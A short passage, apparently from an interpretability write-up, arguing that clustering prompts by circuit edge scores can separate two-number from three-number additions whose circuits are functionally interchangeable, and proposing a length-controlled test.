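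Clusters can also separate cleanly when the circuits don't differ in function. The clusters perfectly separated additions of two numbers from additions of three, yet the circuits for these variants are practically interchangeable, each matching the other's faithfulness (0.93 and 0.90). The edge scores may reflect a prompt's length or layout as well as the mechanism that produces the answer. One could test this by clustering prompts that vary in length but require the same computation, and checking whether the clusters still form.
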